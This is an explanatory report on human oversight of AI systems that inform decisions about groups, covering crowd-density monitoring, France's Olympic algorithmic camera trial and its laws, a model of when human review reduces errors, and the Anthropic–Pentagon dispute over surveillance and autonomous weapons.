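# Keeping a human operator responsible when AI informs decisions about groups of people

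## What it means for AI to inform a decision about a group while a human decides

Public authorities, armies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions about groups of people. Software estimates how many people are in a square, ranks neighbourhoods for police patrols, picks benefit files for investigation or proposes military targets. Many laws, and many organisations that use such software, limit it to informing decisions. It supplies a number, an alert or a list, and a person decides what to do and is responsible for the decision. Around the 2024 Olympic Games, for example, France tested AI cameras that could raise alerts about crowds but could not make decisions.

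In this report, a group decision is one act or rule that affects many people at once, whoever makes it. The human operator is the person who receives the system's output and has the formal power to act on it, change it or ignore it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system and employs or directs the operator. An operator overrides the system by departing from its recommendation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) similarly defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene.

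### From sensor to action

On King's Day, when the Dutch celebrate their king's birthday, the town of Emmen holds open-access events in its centre, so nobody knows beforehand how many visitors will come. *Crowd management solutions* (Duives, 2025) describes how the town monitored one square, 100 by 50 metres, using fifteen sensors and feeds on traffic, car parks, public transport and the weather. The sensor company's software was the model. It turned the signals into an estimate of crowd density in people per square metre, which was the score.

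The next step in the chain is the threshold, the value above which a system raises an alert or puts a case on a list. Emmen had no formal threshold as far as Duives knows, but most Dutch events work with an informal limit of two people per square metre, which is about 10,000 people on this square. The operators were the crowd management team, who read the figures on a digital dashboard and chose which measures to take and when. Such a team can block streets, post warnings on Instagram or send staff to ask people to leave.

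The chain ends with review, when somebody checks whether the action was right and whether the model or the threshold needs changing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers by who does the checking. A person corrects single outputs in real time before they do harm, developers watch performance over many cases and retrain or redesign the system, and compliance officers enforce rules and contracts. One person can hold more than one of these roles.

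Before the Emmen team looked at its dashboard, other people had already chosen what to measure and decided to average it over the square. An average can hide a dangerous spot. Duives points out, about a similar system on the Delft university campus, that overall density can stay within bounds while everyone stands in the same corner. Nobody has yet established a quantitative relation between density measurements and the risk of an incident, so an analyst has to judge how dangerous a given density is. Two people per square metre may be harmless on a square for a long time, but alarming if 40,000 football supporters will arrive in the next quarter of an hour.

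Systems also differ in how much they give the operator. Emmen's gave only a measurement, without a forecast or advice. A fuller system would predict the crowd's movements, compare possible measures and recommend one, but Duives finds few in use that do all this. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The terms are their own, but the distinction is useful because a team given a crowd density has to think of a response itself, whereas a team advised to close the north entrance only has to agree.

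### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The usual terms for the operator's position come from the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by how much a person is involved in using them, and people now use the same terms for civilian systems.

With a human in the loop, a person approves each action. Israel's Iron Dome, as Human Rights Watch described it in 2012, detects an incoming rocket by radar and sends a recommended response to an operator, who must decide almost at once whether to give the command to fire.

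With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. According to the military writer Peter W. Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, the American C-RAM, a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, works this way, and its operator has half a second to veto its action.

When humans are out of the loop, the system runs without anyone taking part. ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system of the US Geological Survey (USGS), sends alerts to phones automatically because a warning must go out extremely fast to be useful. On 4 December 2025, it announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the error to readings from five seismometers. Faulty communications had corrupted the readings from three of the seismometers, a fourth had malfunctioned,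 and the fifth had picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against false alerts did not stop the alert.

These labels describe formal power, and they can make human control sound stronger than it is. According to a US Army publication, C-RAM operators "certify" each target, which would put them in the loop, but in Singer's description of the same gun they have only a veto. Human Rights Watch itself counts a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the human on the loop might as well be absent. Iron Dome's operator, who approves each launch, and a crowd manager in Emmen are both in the loop, but the Iron Dome operator has far less time to think than the crowd manager and hardly more than a C-RAM operator.

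### Kinds of group decision

Some decisions affect everyone in a group at once. When a stationmaster closes a station or a mayor clears a square, the order applies to everyone there, whatever each person was doing. It takes effect within minutes, and an appeal the following month comes too late to undo its effects. Delay is also risky, because a crowd may become dangerous while the operator checks the figures.

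Other decisions direct attention to a place or a category of people. For example, a police force sends patrols to the streets with the highest scores, or an inspectorate visits one branch of industry first. People on those streets then face more stops and a greater chance that an officer notices an offence that would go unnoticed elsewhere, even though the decision itself formally takes nothing from them. If the patrols' reports feed into the next round of scores, those streets can keep scoring high partly because they were patrolled more.

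Sorting many individuals by one rule looks more like ordinary casework, because each person gets their own result, such as a benefit check, a dismissal or a grade. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school-leaving and other exam grades based on each school's past results. According to the EDPS, about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and students from disadvantaged backgrounds suffered most. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

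The kinds overlap. A list of benefit files directs an investigator's attention and also sorts claimants into those who face questions and those who do not. Even if the investigator reviews each file carefully and reaches a separate conclusion on it, somebody else has already made a decision about the group by selecting the files.

### What changes when the decision is about many people

In 2017 the police in Durham, in the north of England, introduced a tool to inform decisions about individual suspects rather than groups. It rated each suspect's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high, and an officer then chose between custody and rehabilitation. The rating may have influenced the officer, but the officer could check it against the facts of that suspect's case.

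Whoever sets a threshold for a whole population decides for everyone at once how to trade missed cases against false alarms. Suppose an agency scores 100,000 benefit files, of which 1,000 contain fraud. At one threshold, the system lists 800 of the fraudulent files and wrongly lists 5 percent of the other 99,000, or 4,950, so about one in seven listed files contains fraud. At a higher threshold, it lists 600 fraudulent files and 2 percent of the honest ones, or 1,980, so nearly one in four contains fraud. Raising the threshold spares 2,970 honest claimants an investigation, but 200 more frauds go undetected. The investigator can clear any file on the list but does not make that trade-off.

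A single model also repeats its mistake in every similar case, whereas investigators with different blind spots make different mistakes. An operator who sees cases one at a time may not notice the pattern. If a model lists single parents too often, for example, the error is visible only in the totals, not in any individual file. Gaube and colleagues therefore make monitoring fairness between groups part of longer-term oversight, which uses data gathered over days or weeks.

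The people on the receiving end may be no better placed. The EDPS warns that individuals are not always aware of automated decision-making about them. A claimant under investigation may never learn that a score came first. Someone who lives on a heavily patrolled street, or who found the square closed, usually gets no decision with their name on it, and so has nothing to appeal. (Ofqual's students at least had a grade to contest.)

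### Responsibility for a wrong evacuation

"Responsible" has several meanings, which diverge when something goes wrong. On 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County officials issued an evacuation warning meant for people near the Kenneth Fire, one of several wildfires in the area. It went to nearly 10 million people, most of them miles from any danger. No AI was involved, which makes the different meanings easier to separate.

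Causal responsibility concerns what brought the outcome about. A congressional report, summarised by Insurance Journal (2025), found that the officials had coded the warning correctly for a limited area. The location data failed to reach the federal alert channel, possibly because of a network disruption, and without it the system defaulted to the whole county. The Long Beach Post, citing the same report, said that Genasys, which supplied the software, did not tell the county that the data was missing. The causes therefore include an official's action, the lost location data, the default setting and Genasys's failure to report the loss. Danforth, speaking for Genasys, told the Los Angeles Times (2025), "Is it our software? I don't know."

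A person is morally responsible for something when it is fitting to praise or blame them for it, and most philosophers think this requires knowledge and control. The official who sent the warning helped cause the panic but seems blameless, because they marked the right area and had no reason to think the marking would disappear. Whoever made the whole county the default is a better candidate for blame, if they could have foreseen the case. Sometimes blame seems called for but nobody had enough knowledge or control to deserve it, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

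Legal liability means having to pay or face punishment under the law. An employer can have to pay for an employee's mistake without being at fault, and many legal systems shield public bodies from claims over emergency decisions even when they are at fault. In a case like this one, liability would depend on statutes and on the contract between the county and the vendor.

Someone is accountable when they must explain and justify their conduct to others who can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Los Angeles County (2025) called the alerts a "serious breach of public trust" the next day and moved its local notifications to the state's system. Members of Congress investigated and got at least a partial explanation. The county also hired consultants, but KNX News found in *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* that their 130-page report on the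 emergency mentions neither the error nor the investigation.

Suppose a model now predicts the fire's spread and draws the warning area far too wide, and an official approves it within a minute. The official plays a larger part in causing the warning, because a refusal would have stopped it. Whether the official is also more to blame depends on what they could have known about the model's errors and whether a minute was long enough to check. The county would owe the public an explanation either way.

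### When the operator's decision is more than a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong. It leads people to miss problems the system did not flag and to act on mistaken flags. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found the bias in experts as well as novices.

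So an operator's approval may add very little. Someone can also have to answer for a decision that no operator made. After the false earthquake alert, the head of ShakeAlert's operations team said that "nobody dropped the ball", since the alerts are automated (The Washington Times, 2025). Within a week, members of Congress sent the director of the USGS a letter asking for an explanation (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025).

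Duives wants a person to make the final check on any crowd measure because sensors may fail to recognise people under umbrellas, the system may have no data on a violent demonstration that is on its way, and a measure that relieves a platform may leave a huge queue outside the station. These are good reasons today for the operator to decide and to answer for the decision, but better sensors and wider data might remove them. Anyone who would still want a person to decide after that needs a different argument.

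Whether a human decides also depends on what the operator can do. The EDPS calls oversight meaningful when it improves the decisions and is more than a procedural formality or symbolic gesture. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) states that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on design and implementation. Gaube and colleagues regard giving people the responsibility to prevent harm without the power to do so as the most critical failure. Laws differ in how they distinguish human decisions from automated ones, but a deployer can have a person approve the result and sign the form while leaving it unclear whether that person decided anything.

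## The French Olympic camera trial: crowd alerts that may not decide anything

Several French cities, including Nice and Marseille, bought software that analyses security camera images before any law clearly allowed it. In 2022 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, concluded that police could use such software in public places only under a specific law. Parliament passed one for the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 allowed real-time analysis of camera images as an experiment until 31 March 2025, only to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use, for at most a month.

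The practical argument for the software was that there are too many cameras for people to watch. SNCF, the national railway company, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them, according to the official evaluation of the trial, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The software would show those people where to look. A decree listed the eight events the software could detect: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles moving against the normal direction, intrusions into a forbidden area, a person on the ground after a fall, fires, crowd movements and excessive crowd density. The law ruled out facial recognition and any link to other files of personal data.

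### What human primacy forbids

The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court and the government's adviser on bills, had asked for a "principle of human primacy", and Parliament wrote it into article 10. The software may only signal that one of the listed events seems to be happening. Its output alone cannot be the basis for an individual decision or a prosecution. The people who run the software must keep control of it at all times.

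The ban on automatic decisions mentions only individual decisions. An order to close a station entrance applies to everyone who wants to go through it, so for crowd measures the more important rule is that the software may only signal. The words "by itself" also set no minimum for how much an operator must add to an alert, so glancing at the picture and agreeing with the alert could be enough.

The Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which can review French laws before they take effect, upheld the article in its *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023). It had to weigh preventing disorder against the right to privacy. Human control was one of several safeguards that persuaded it, alongside the limits on events and duration, the prefect's authorisation, information for the public and the ban on facial recognition. The Council also tightened the rule that a prefect "may"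 end an authorisation once the reasons for it have gone, reading it as a duty to do so immediately. It could assess human control only from the text of the law, since no operator would receive a live alert under it until April 2024.

The national human rights commission, the CNCDH, doubted that the text would be enough. In June 2024 it warned that automation bias would lead the human agent to follow the machine more than control it. It asked the authorities to work out how to guarantee the agent's autonomy in practice.

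### How an alert reached an operator

When the software detected an event, it recorded the camera, the time and the type of event, which the operator received as an alert. The alert did not show which part of the picture had triggered it. At SNCF, it appeared in the video system that operators used every day. They could check it against any of the 11,000 cameras in Paris-region stations, most of which had no AI attached.

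RATP, which runs the Paris metro, put its operators in a separate room because extra screens would have been hard to fit into the security control room. The operators checked each alert first, in pairs if they were unsure, and sent the control room any that looked real. The control room then decided whether to send someone. This arrangement also meant two sets of people looked at an alert before anyone acted on it.

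These operators were in the loop for every alert. When a camera raised no alert, no person judged whether anything was wrong there unless somebody happened to be watching that camera.

The operators' corrections did not improve the software either, because the state had excluded systems that keep learning in use. Performance stayed as it was on delivery, apart from the effect of changes to the settings.

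### Choices made before anyone looked

Somebody had to choose those settings for each camera during a calibration phase: which events to detect, in which part of the picture, and above what value. An interior ministry official supervised this work, which needed no authorisation from a prefect. At first, SNCF spent almost two weeks calibrating before an event. Cannes, the only town to join the trial, had four days to calibrate before its 2024 film festival, because a ministry official had to be present.

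One threshold for excessive density was more than 5 people per square metre. At that setting, the software doesn't alert the operator to a crowd of 4 per square metre, which is twice the informal limit at most Dutch events. A threshold of 5 may be sensible for a busy station concourse, but whoever chose it decided how full the place could get before the software alerted an operator.

The speed setting for RATP's crowd-movement detection was so high that operators, who had the right to reject crowd-movement alerts, received none during the Games. RATP had wanted direct access to Wintics, the software supplier, to run simulations and perhaps train the system on crowd movements. It told the Comité d'évaluation that the ministry's centralised arrangements were excessive.

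The choice of cameras also limited what the software could detect. After difficulties at the Gare de Lyon in Paris on 30 July 2024, SNCF checked whether the software had missed a dangerous density. It found that none of the cameras set up to measure density could have detected one, given what they had in view. SNCF had also limited itself to 300 camera feeds at a time, partly because more would have needed extra servers and calibration, and because it paid for a licence for each camera.

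The person at the screen made few of these choices. The division of work varied, because the Paris police trained their operators to set up the detections, in a two-hour course that also covered keeping the event log. Still, if a crowd had become dangerous without an alert, the operator could have explained only a small part of why they did nothing. An investigator would also have had to ask who placed the camera, who drew the detection zone and who set the threshold.

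### What the alerts were worth

By the end of 2024, the trial had covered about 30 events and 70 places, with around 800 cameras. The committee that evaluated it, the Comité d'évaluation, included SNCF, RATP and the police, as well as independent members, four of them members of parliament. It found detection broadly satisfactory for intrusions, direction of movement and density, and uncertain for crowd movements. Results were uneven for abandoned objects and weapons, and very poor for fires and fallen people. The Paris police stopped trying to detect falls after calibration because the software confused people on the ground with objects of similar size.

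SNCF counted two crowd movements, too few to judge, and five density detections, all correct. Five correct detections are weak evidence of reliability, because a system whose density alerts were right only 55 percent of the time would still get all five right about one time in twenty.

The count also leaves out anything the software missed. To find missed events, people have to watch the same feeds and compare what they see with the alerts, and the deployers rarely had the staff for it. The committee asked several times for checks on a sample and got them only from some deployers, now and then. It would also have liked staff to stage incidents, such as leaving a bag or walking into a forbidden area, to see whether an alert came. At Vaires-sur-Marne, a Paralympic venue east of Paris, the software had picked up two police patrols in a forbidden zone. Nobody had checked whether other patrols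 had passed unnoticed until the committee asked. (None had.)

Abandoned objects produced far more alerts. SNCF received 270, of which 168 were false and 21 were judged relevant, so more than nine in ten gave no reason to act. The other 81 were neither false nor relevant, as could happen with a real suitcase whose owner is standing a few steps away.

These figures count against the CNCDH's warning, at least for this use. The SNCF operator had to check whether each alert had a real cause and mattered, and an operator who followed every alert would have sent staff to many harmless bags. But it is fairly easy to stay independent of a system that is usually wrong. Operators may instead stop taking it seriously, and the committee noted that too many false alerts reduced their confidence in the software. The CNCDH's worry applies more to a system that is nearly always right, where the rare error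 looks like every other alert. The five density detections are far too few to show how operators would treat such a system.

The Comité d'évaluation describes the number of interventions prompted by the AI as residual and the number of arrests as very small. At SNCF, one alert led to an official report of an offence after a person entered a railway tunnel closed to the public, and another led to the arrest of someone who had walked onto the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord. No alert at RATP led to an official report, and none in Cannes led to an arrest. Both SNCF cases involved one person in a forbidden place, so they provide little evidence about decisions on crowds.

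Part of the reason was that so many police, soldiers, transport staff and volunteers were working at the Games that the software had little to add. The authorities wanted as little risk as possible, so they relied on people rather than an experimental system. The committee thought the software would be more useful at ordinary events, but only if enough staff were free to respond to its alerts.

The report on the tunnel intrusion names the operator who saw the offence and does not mention the software. The committee was told that a human had made the detection, since the operator saw the person live on the screen and called the railway's security team. This closely follows the principle of human primacy, but it also means that someone contesting the offence will not learn from the report why the operator was looking at that tunnel at that moment.

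### Whether to show the reason for an alert

RATP wanted each alert to show its reason, for instance by outlining the bag or the person in the picture, but SNCF feared that this would influence the operator.

Both had a point. In a full station, an operator may take a long time to find one bag, and if they cannot find it, they do not know whether the software was wrong or they missed something. If the software has mistaken a litter bin for a bag, an outline makes the error obvious. But it also draws the operator's eyes to the software's answer before they have formed their own view, and they may then pay less attention to the rest of the picture. An outline would help less with density alerts, which concern the whole crowd. The operator would probably learn more from the estimated number of people and the threshold it had passed.

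SNCF's position fits the wording of article 10 better, because the law limits an alert to naming the event. But withholding the reason for an alert from operators protects their independence only if they have the time and skill to look for themselves. Their training was short. RATP gave about an hour on the software, plus some teaching on data protection. The Paris police added nothing specific on civil liberties or ethics, which they regarded as part of every officer's basic training. SNCF gave three two-hour modules, including one on ethics, which it had introduced on its own initiative.

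### The civil liberties verdict and the critics

The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the system, as it stood, did not infringe civil liberties in its design or use. It also found that the public had been poorly informed. It considered the decision to drop the system, prolong it or make it permanent a political choice outside its task. Its finding on civil liberties applies to a narrow version of the technology, without facial recognition, drones or software that learns from the footage it analyses.

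Critics object less to this version than to what may follow it. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net has campaigned against algorithmic video surveillance for years. Its *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) describes a strategy of small steps, in which each extension is still called an experiment and the public never gets a real debate on the policy as a whole. The group also says the authorities interpret "risk" broadly enough to include Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain football matches.

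Another objection is to the analysis itself, which the CNIL said in its 2022 position changes both the degree and the nature of street surveillance when software looks for suspicious behaviour. Grégoire de Lasteyrie, a vice-president of the Paris region's transport authority, takes the opposite view. He argues that the region would be fully entitled to hire 80,000 people to watch its 80,000 cameras live, according to Clubic's *Valérie Pécresse veut tester la reconnaissance faciale dans les transports à Paris*.

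If he is right, the software only makes a lawful activity affordable. But the comparison is flawed because nobody would hire those 80,000 people, and the cost of watching has until now helped limit how much anyone watched. Human primacy does not settle this dispute because it governs what happens after an alert, when the software has already analysed the movements of everyone in view, including people who triggered no alert.

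### What Parliament and the courts have done since

The trial's legal basis expired on 31 March 2025. Parliament had tried to extend it through an amendment to a bill on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck out the amendment on 24 April 2025. The Council ruled on procedural grounds, because the amendment had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). The decision therefore did not depend on whether the cameras or their operators had worked as promised.

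The law committee of the Sénat, the upper house, found the evaluation's results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it. Supporters of an extension cited this uncertainty in their favour. One told the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, that preparations for 2024 had been too short to learn what the technology could do, but that an experiment should not go on for ever.

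The government's bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps extended the camera trial to 31 December 2027. *Amendement n° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025), from the Socialist group, would have deleted the extension, and *Amendement n° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) would have ended it a year earlier. Both failed, and the extension became law.

Outside the experiment, the courts still require a specific law for such analysis. On 30 January 2026 the Conseil d'État sided with the CNIL against the city of Nice and ruled that no law allowed systematic algorithmic analysis of camera images, according to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations*. A city therefore cannot make its system lawful just by promising that a person looks at every alert.

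Parliament meanwhile widened the exception. In May 2026 the Senate received a *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026), a bill to bring such analysis into general use, and debated a more limited extension in the government's public order bill, RIPOST. Under the Senate's wording, a prefect could have authorised the analysis in certain buildings for as long as the camera system itself had permission to run. The extension was removed from the bill at one stage, and members of the Assemblée nationale proposed amendments to restore it.

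The camera trial was in the final text of the bill. On 14 August the Constitutional Council struck down seven provisions, on subjects such as firework shops and new drivers, according to La Gazette France's *Sécurité du quotidien*. The camera trial remained, and the law, dated 18 August 2026, took effect.

The trial now runs until the end of 2030. It still covers events, and now also covers buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious harm, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. An authorisation for such a place can last up to three months, a limit Clubic credits to the Constitutional Council, and the prefect can renew it for as long as the threat persists. La Quadrature du Net expects this to make the analysis almost permanent in some places. The operator's role has not changed, and a person still has to decide what to do about each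 alert.

That role was designed for events lasting a few days, with extra staff on duty. At a station under permanent analysis, the same operators would also receive alerts on ordinary weekdays. The trial offers little evidence about those conditions, although the committee thought the software would be more useful if it ran for longer.

The interior minister still has to list the places concerned in an order that lawyers were awaiting in early October. The transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, has mentioned the Gare du Nord, airports and Marseille's Saint-Charles station, according to *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l'essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST* (Başhoruz, 2026). Valérie Pécresse, who heads the Paris region, already wants to use the software every day across the region's whole transport network against fights and serious violence. Céline Malaisé, who leads the left-wing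 opposition on the regional council, calls that illegal under the present law, which still reserves the technique for major events and exposed places.

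## Temporary limitation or principled choice: how to tell which reason is at work

The French principle of human primacy keeps the decision with a person, but its wording doesn't show whether its supporters distrust today's software or think no software should ever decide. The first reason reflects a temporary limitation and lapses once systems are good enough, or once someone can show that they are. The second is a principled choice and would still hold if the system made fewer errors than the human.

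A reason for having a human decide is principled if the person who gave it would still hold to it when the system was so much more accurate than the operator that the operator's checks no longer improved the results. Otherwise, the reason rests on a temporary limitation. For example, Duives wants a final human check on crowd measures partly because sensors can't count people under umbrellas, and better sensors would remove that reason. The view that only an official whom voters can dismiss should close a public square is principled, because it doesn't depend on how accurate the system is.

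A rule can rest on both temporary and principled reasons, so the test applies to each reason separately. The test doesn't show which reasons are good, because a temporary reason can be overwhelming for decades and a principle can be mistaken.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

The most common temporary reason is that the system makes mistakes and an operator can catch them. Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, c the probability that the operator catches a wrong output, and w the probability that the operator overturns a right one. The errors left after review are the wrong outputs the operator missed plus the right ones they overturned:

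combined error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose an operator catches 40 percent of a system's wrong outputs and mistakenly overturns 1 percent of its right ones. If the system gets 500 of 10,000 outputs wrong, the operator catches 200 of them and overturns 95 of the 9,500 right ones. That leaves 395 errors, so review lowers the error rate from 5 percent to 3.95 percent. Now suppose the vendor improves the system until it gets only 100 wrong. The same operator catches 40 and overturns 99 of the 9,900 right ones, which leaves 159 errors. Review now raises the error rate from 1 percent to 1.59 percent, although the operator is as careful as before.

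Review stops helping when e falls to w/(w + c), which is about 2.4 percent here. This can be well below the operator's own error rate. An operator who would get 10 percent of cases wrong unaided can still improve a system that gets 5 percent wrong, if they notice mistakes that the system misses. To show that review is useless, a vendor would therefore have to compare the system alone with the system and operator together, not just with the operator alone.

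The operator's rates can change too. If operators become less watchful as mistakes become rare, and c falls to 20 percent, review stops helping once the system's error rate drops to about 4.8 percent. An operator who catches 80 percent of wrong outputs and overturns only one right output in a thousand remains useful until the error rate drops to about 0.12 percent. Better training and more time can therefore keep an accuracy-based reason valid for longer.

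The formula also counts all errors equally. If letting a wrong output through does ten times as much harm as overturning a right one, an operator with the original rates is worth having until the AI's error rate drops to about 0.25 percent. The ratio may be even higher for an air strike, where wrongly approving a target can kill a family and wrongly refusing one may only lose an opportunity. In an evacuation, rejecting a correct warning may kill more people than accepting a false one. Accuracy can therefore stop being a reason for review, but the error rate at which this happens depends on the decision.

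### One model at a hundred stations

When one model makes decisions about many groups, its average error rate also doesn't show whether mistakes happen together. Suppose a model decides each day whether to close an entrance at each of 100 stations, and 1 percent of its decisions are wrong. If the mistakes are unrelated, about one station a day gets a wrong decision, and ten almost never do on the same day. But a faulty update could affect every station at once, so that the model is right everywhere for 99 days and wrong at all 100 stations on the next. The average is still one wrong decision a day, but on the bad day no neighbouring station can take the diverted passengers.

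Separate operators spread their mistakes more evenly, but their shared training and instructions keep the spread from being perfect. If each station has an operator with the original rates, about 40 of the 100 catch the mistake on the bad day, and about one overturns a right decision on each good day. The average rises from 1 wrong decision a day to 1.59, but the number on the worst day falls from 100 to about 60, and a transport authority might reasonably accept that.

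Letting operators warn each other would help more. If the 100 operators notice mistakes independently, at least one will almost certainly spot the fault, and a central team could then switch the model off everywhere. But they may all miss the fault if they all see the same convincing figure.

A lower average error rate does not remove this worry, but other evidence could. The authority could try each update at a few stations first, or run two differently built models and show that they rarely fail together. The reason for keeping operators would then no longer apply, so it is still a temporary one.

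### Hard cases and missing evidence

Unfamiliar situations, such as the five bad readings behind ShakeAlert's false alert, are a reason to keep an operator responsible because tests on past data contain few examples of them. Before setting this reason aside, a deployer would need test results from places and events unlike those in the training data, and operators' results on the same cases for comparison. It would also help if the system could recognise an unfamiliar case and pass it to an operator. Nobody can list every unfamiliar situation in advance, so the deployer might let the system act alone only in conditions that the tests covered.

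The system's lack of context is an easier reason to investigate. An operator may know from a steward's phone call that a demonstration is on its way, while the system has no data about it. The deployer can record what operators knew each time they overrode a recommendation, and check whether they were right. If most good overrides depended on three kinds of information, engineers can try to supply all three to the system. Missing context stops being a reason to keep the operator responsible when operators' extra information no longer improves their decisions.

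Manipulation is harder to rule out, because an opponent who learns how the system works will look for the cases it gets wrong. A good record from last year may therefore mean little. The relevant test is to have skilled people try to deceive the system, and try again after every change to it. Even good results hold only until someone finds a new trick. People can also deceive, bribe or frighten operators, so a comparison between the system and operators has to include attacks on both.

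A system may also be reliable without anyone having shown it. If a system makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 1 percent. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 independent trials without a mistake. Alerts from one station on one evening are not independent, so 300 of them do not count as 300 trials. Dangerous crowd surges are so rare that unproven reliability, though a temporary reason for keeping a human operator responsible, could remain one for a very long time unless staged events and simulations are realistic enough to count as trials.

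### Anthropic's two red lines

A dispute between the US company Anthropic and the Pentagon involved both kinds of reason. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive defended both in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026).

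Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, he wrote, and powerful AI can assemble them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. This objection grows stronger as the technology improves, because a more accurate system would produce a fuller picture. Having an operator check each profile would not answer it, because Amodei objects to the surveillance itself. He also thinks such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up. If Congress banned it, a contract limited to lawful uses would exclude it, and Anthropic could drop its own clause against surveillance without giving up the principle.

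He treated fully autonomous weapons differently. He wrote that these weapons, which select and attack targets with no human in the loop, "may prove critical for our national defense", but he objected that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but says it did not accept. If such research succeeded, this reason would no longer apply. Anthropic repeated both reasons the next day in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026).

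Amodei also wrote that, without proper oversight, such weapons cannot be relied upon to show the critical judgement of trained troops, and that they need guardrails that don't exist today. The phrase "relied upon" suggests that the first reason is a temporary limit on performance, which researchers could study by giving soldiers and systems the same difficult scenarios. It would be a principle if he meant that only a person can exercise such judgement. The lack of guardrails is temporary too, but no error rate can show that somebody has built them, because a weapon could hit the right target every time and still come with no rule about who may launch it.

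He had given another reason in an essay that January. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his main concern about autonomous weapons was too few "fingers on the button", since a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire on their fellow citizens. This concern passes the test for a principle because more reliable drones make it worse. Having a single operator approve every strike would not address it; a design would need several people who can each refuse.

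So the research Amodei offered could remove one of his objections while strengthening another. He may well hold both, but someone who read only the February statement could conclude that Anthropic would agree to autonomous weapons as soon as a model was good enough. The statement also gives no required error rate and names nobody to judge whether a model meets it. Anthropic has released newer models since, but readers can't tell from the statement how much closer they are to being good enough.

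### Who may end the limit

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons "that operate without human involvement", AP reported. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth later said that the United States does not let AI make lethal targeting decisions, according to Tarabay, Tiron and Judson (2026). Existing US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, but "appropriate" can be interpreted broadly.

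The Pentagon objected to a company setting the limit. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said that Congress, the president and the agencies should make such rules, and that it was "not democratic" for a company to add its own, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He also mentioned a drone swarm attacking a base faster than a human can react. Requiring human approval in that case could lead to deaths on the base.

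Both sides publicly accepted human involvement for now, so much of their disagreement about weapons was over who could decide when to relax it. Anthropic knows how its models fail, but it could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its policy. The Pentagon knows its operations and answers to elected politicians, but it would be judging a weapon it wants to use. Neither is an obvious choice to assess reliability alone.

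Michael also claimed that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He cited a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, the company's leaders told officials to call them in real time for permission to depart from a red line. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage policies. But if officers did have to call a vendor for permission during an attack, the vendor would become a kind of operator.

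On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but the two sides kept exchanging draft contract language. On 3 March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the next morning Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close". On 27 August the California court ruled one designation unlawful, partly because it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other 2–1. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the second law does not require a bad motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that honestly and openly enforces restrictions on its product.

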